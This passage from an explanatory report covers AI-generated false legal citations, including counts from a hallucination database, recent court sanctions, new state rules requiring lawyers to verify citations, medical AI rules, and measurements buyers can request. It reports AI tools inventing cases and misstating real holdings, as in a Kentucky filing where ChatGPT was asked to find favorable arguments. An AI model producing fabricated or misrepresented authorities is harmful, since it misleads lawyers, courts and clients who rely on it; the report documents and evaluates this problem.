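Charlotin's database contained 2,203 matters when Demir consulted it on October 19, 2026, and 1,264 of them were from that year. It had contained about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Because the October total included 939 matters from before 2026, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The growth in the total therefore slightly overstates the recent increase, but there were still more matters from 2026 than from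 all earlier years combined.

Many of these cases involve people without lawyers. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill AI, which sells legal AI, counts the US decisions in the database that involve a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

The CaseHOLD test most closely resembles the error of citing a real authority that doesn't support the claim, though invented cases get more attention. This error appears in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), and one filing can contain both kinds. In a Kentucky case from November 2025, a lawyer said he had found relevant cases himself and then asked ChatGPT to highlight the favorable arguments in them. The database records two misrepresented cases and three fabricated ones in that matter. When a model is asked to do this and a case contains no favorable argument, it should say so.

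Specialized research tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that tools that search legal databases before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Newer versions may do better, but Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

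Recent penalties vary widely:

- A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false AI citations. In October 2026 the judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that three filings contained inaccurate or fictitious cases and holdings.
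- In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Such amounts give a rough idea of *k*. Suppose an unnecessary lookup costs $50 of a lawyer's time and one wrong citation in 50 leads to a $3,000 sanction. The expected sanction per wrong citation is then $60, so *k* is 1.2 before counting any harm to the client or the lawyer's reputation. The 1-in-50 figure is invented, and court records aren't enough to calculate the real one because they show how many errors judges noticed, but not how many filings used AI or how many errors nobody caught.

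### What courts and legislatures require of lawyers

Several US states have responded with rules about checking citations, all of which place the duty on a person.

California's governor signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) lists it as Chapter 858 of that year's statutes. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, the bill requires a lawyer responsible for a court filing to personally read and verify every citation in it. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* says the bill also prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to AI and requires them to disclose AI use in filings.

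The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would also require lawyers to check that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The State Bar had not adopted the proposal by October, according to Demir.

Under proposed amendments in Texas, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, would confirm that they had verified its accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The Supreme Court of Texas expected the amendments to take effect on October 1, 2026, but allowed for changes after public comment (*Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13*, 2026). Florida's Supreme Court adopted a similar duty in May (Arnold, *Florida High Court Adopts AI Policy For Lawyers*, 2026).

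The California proposal and the Texas rule may treat the CaseHOLD kind of error differently. An official comment on the Texas rule excludes disputes about how to interpret or apply existing authorities, so a lawyer who cites a real case for a holding it doesn't quite contain might argue that the rule doesn't apply. That argument would be harder to make under California's wording, which expressly covers authorities taken out of context.

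If a lawyer must read every cited case under these rules anyway, an unnecessary flag on a citation in a draft brief adds almost no work. That favors cautious systems such as the agreement gate, at least for the final check before filing. In early research, unnecessary reviews still take extra time, because most of the cases a lawyer looks at never reach a filing.

However, lawyers who trust the system may read the unflagged citations less carefully, and in Demir's test the gate still accepted a wrong holding for 9.4% of all items. Demir recommends using the system to direct lawyers' attention to the most likely errors, not to replace their reading of the citations.

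### Rules and certificates in medicine

*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes medical rules in the same California package, which ensure that doctors and other licensed providers can use their own professional judgement when AI or clinical decision tools are part of a patient's care. This protects a doctor who rejects a tool's answer, which is different from requiring the tool to withhold one. The protection helps only if the doctor notices that something is wrong, and a plausible wrong diagnosis is hard to notice when the right one isn't on the screen.

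Some products are also certified as medical devices. Prof. Valmed, a subscription tool that answers from retrieved medical documents, is in class IIb, one of the higher risk classes in Europe. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* compared the three systems on 60 cases with no list of options. Each system suggested diagnoses with a probability for each, and three rheumatologists judged the suggestions without knowing which system had made them. This design is closer to a doctor's work than an exam is, and the probabilities could show whether a system is less sure when all its suggestions are wrong. A hospital should ask for that result as well as the certificate, which doesn't show how often a tool fails to abstain.

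### Measurements to ask for

A hospital or law firm that is considering such a system could ask the vendor for the following, or measure it during a trial:

1. The wrong-pick rate and the false-abstention rate, measured together on the buyer's own kind of cases. The test should use the product's actual prompt, reasoning setting and wording for the option to abstain, since each of these can change the result greatly.
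2. The number of test cases with no right answer. No wrong picks in 20 such cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, while none in 200 would put it below about 2%.
3. Separate results for each way an answer can be missing, such as an overruled or nonexistent case in law, or an unlisted diagnosis or missing test result in medicine.
4. For missing facts, how often the system asks for the right one, and whether its answer improves once it has it.
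5. Both error rates at several thresholds. The buyer can then choose a threshold to suit its own *k* and its own share of missing answers. Demir argues that this choice belongs to the lawyer or firm, not the vendor.
6. The total number of items the system flags, including justified flags, and how often staff correct a wrong answer that it did not flag. A trial can measure the second figure by planting a few known errors in test files.
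7. A repeat of the same tests whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because a newer model can be more accurate overall and still abstain less.
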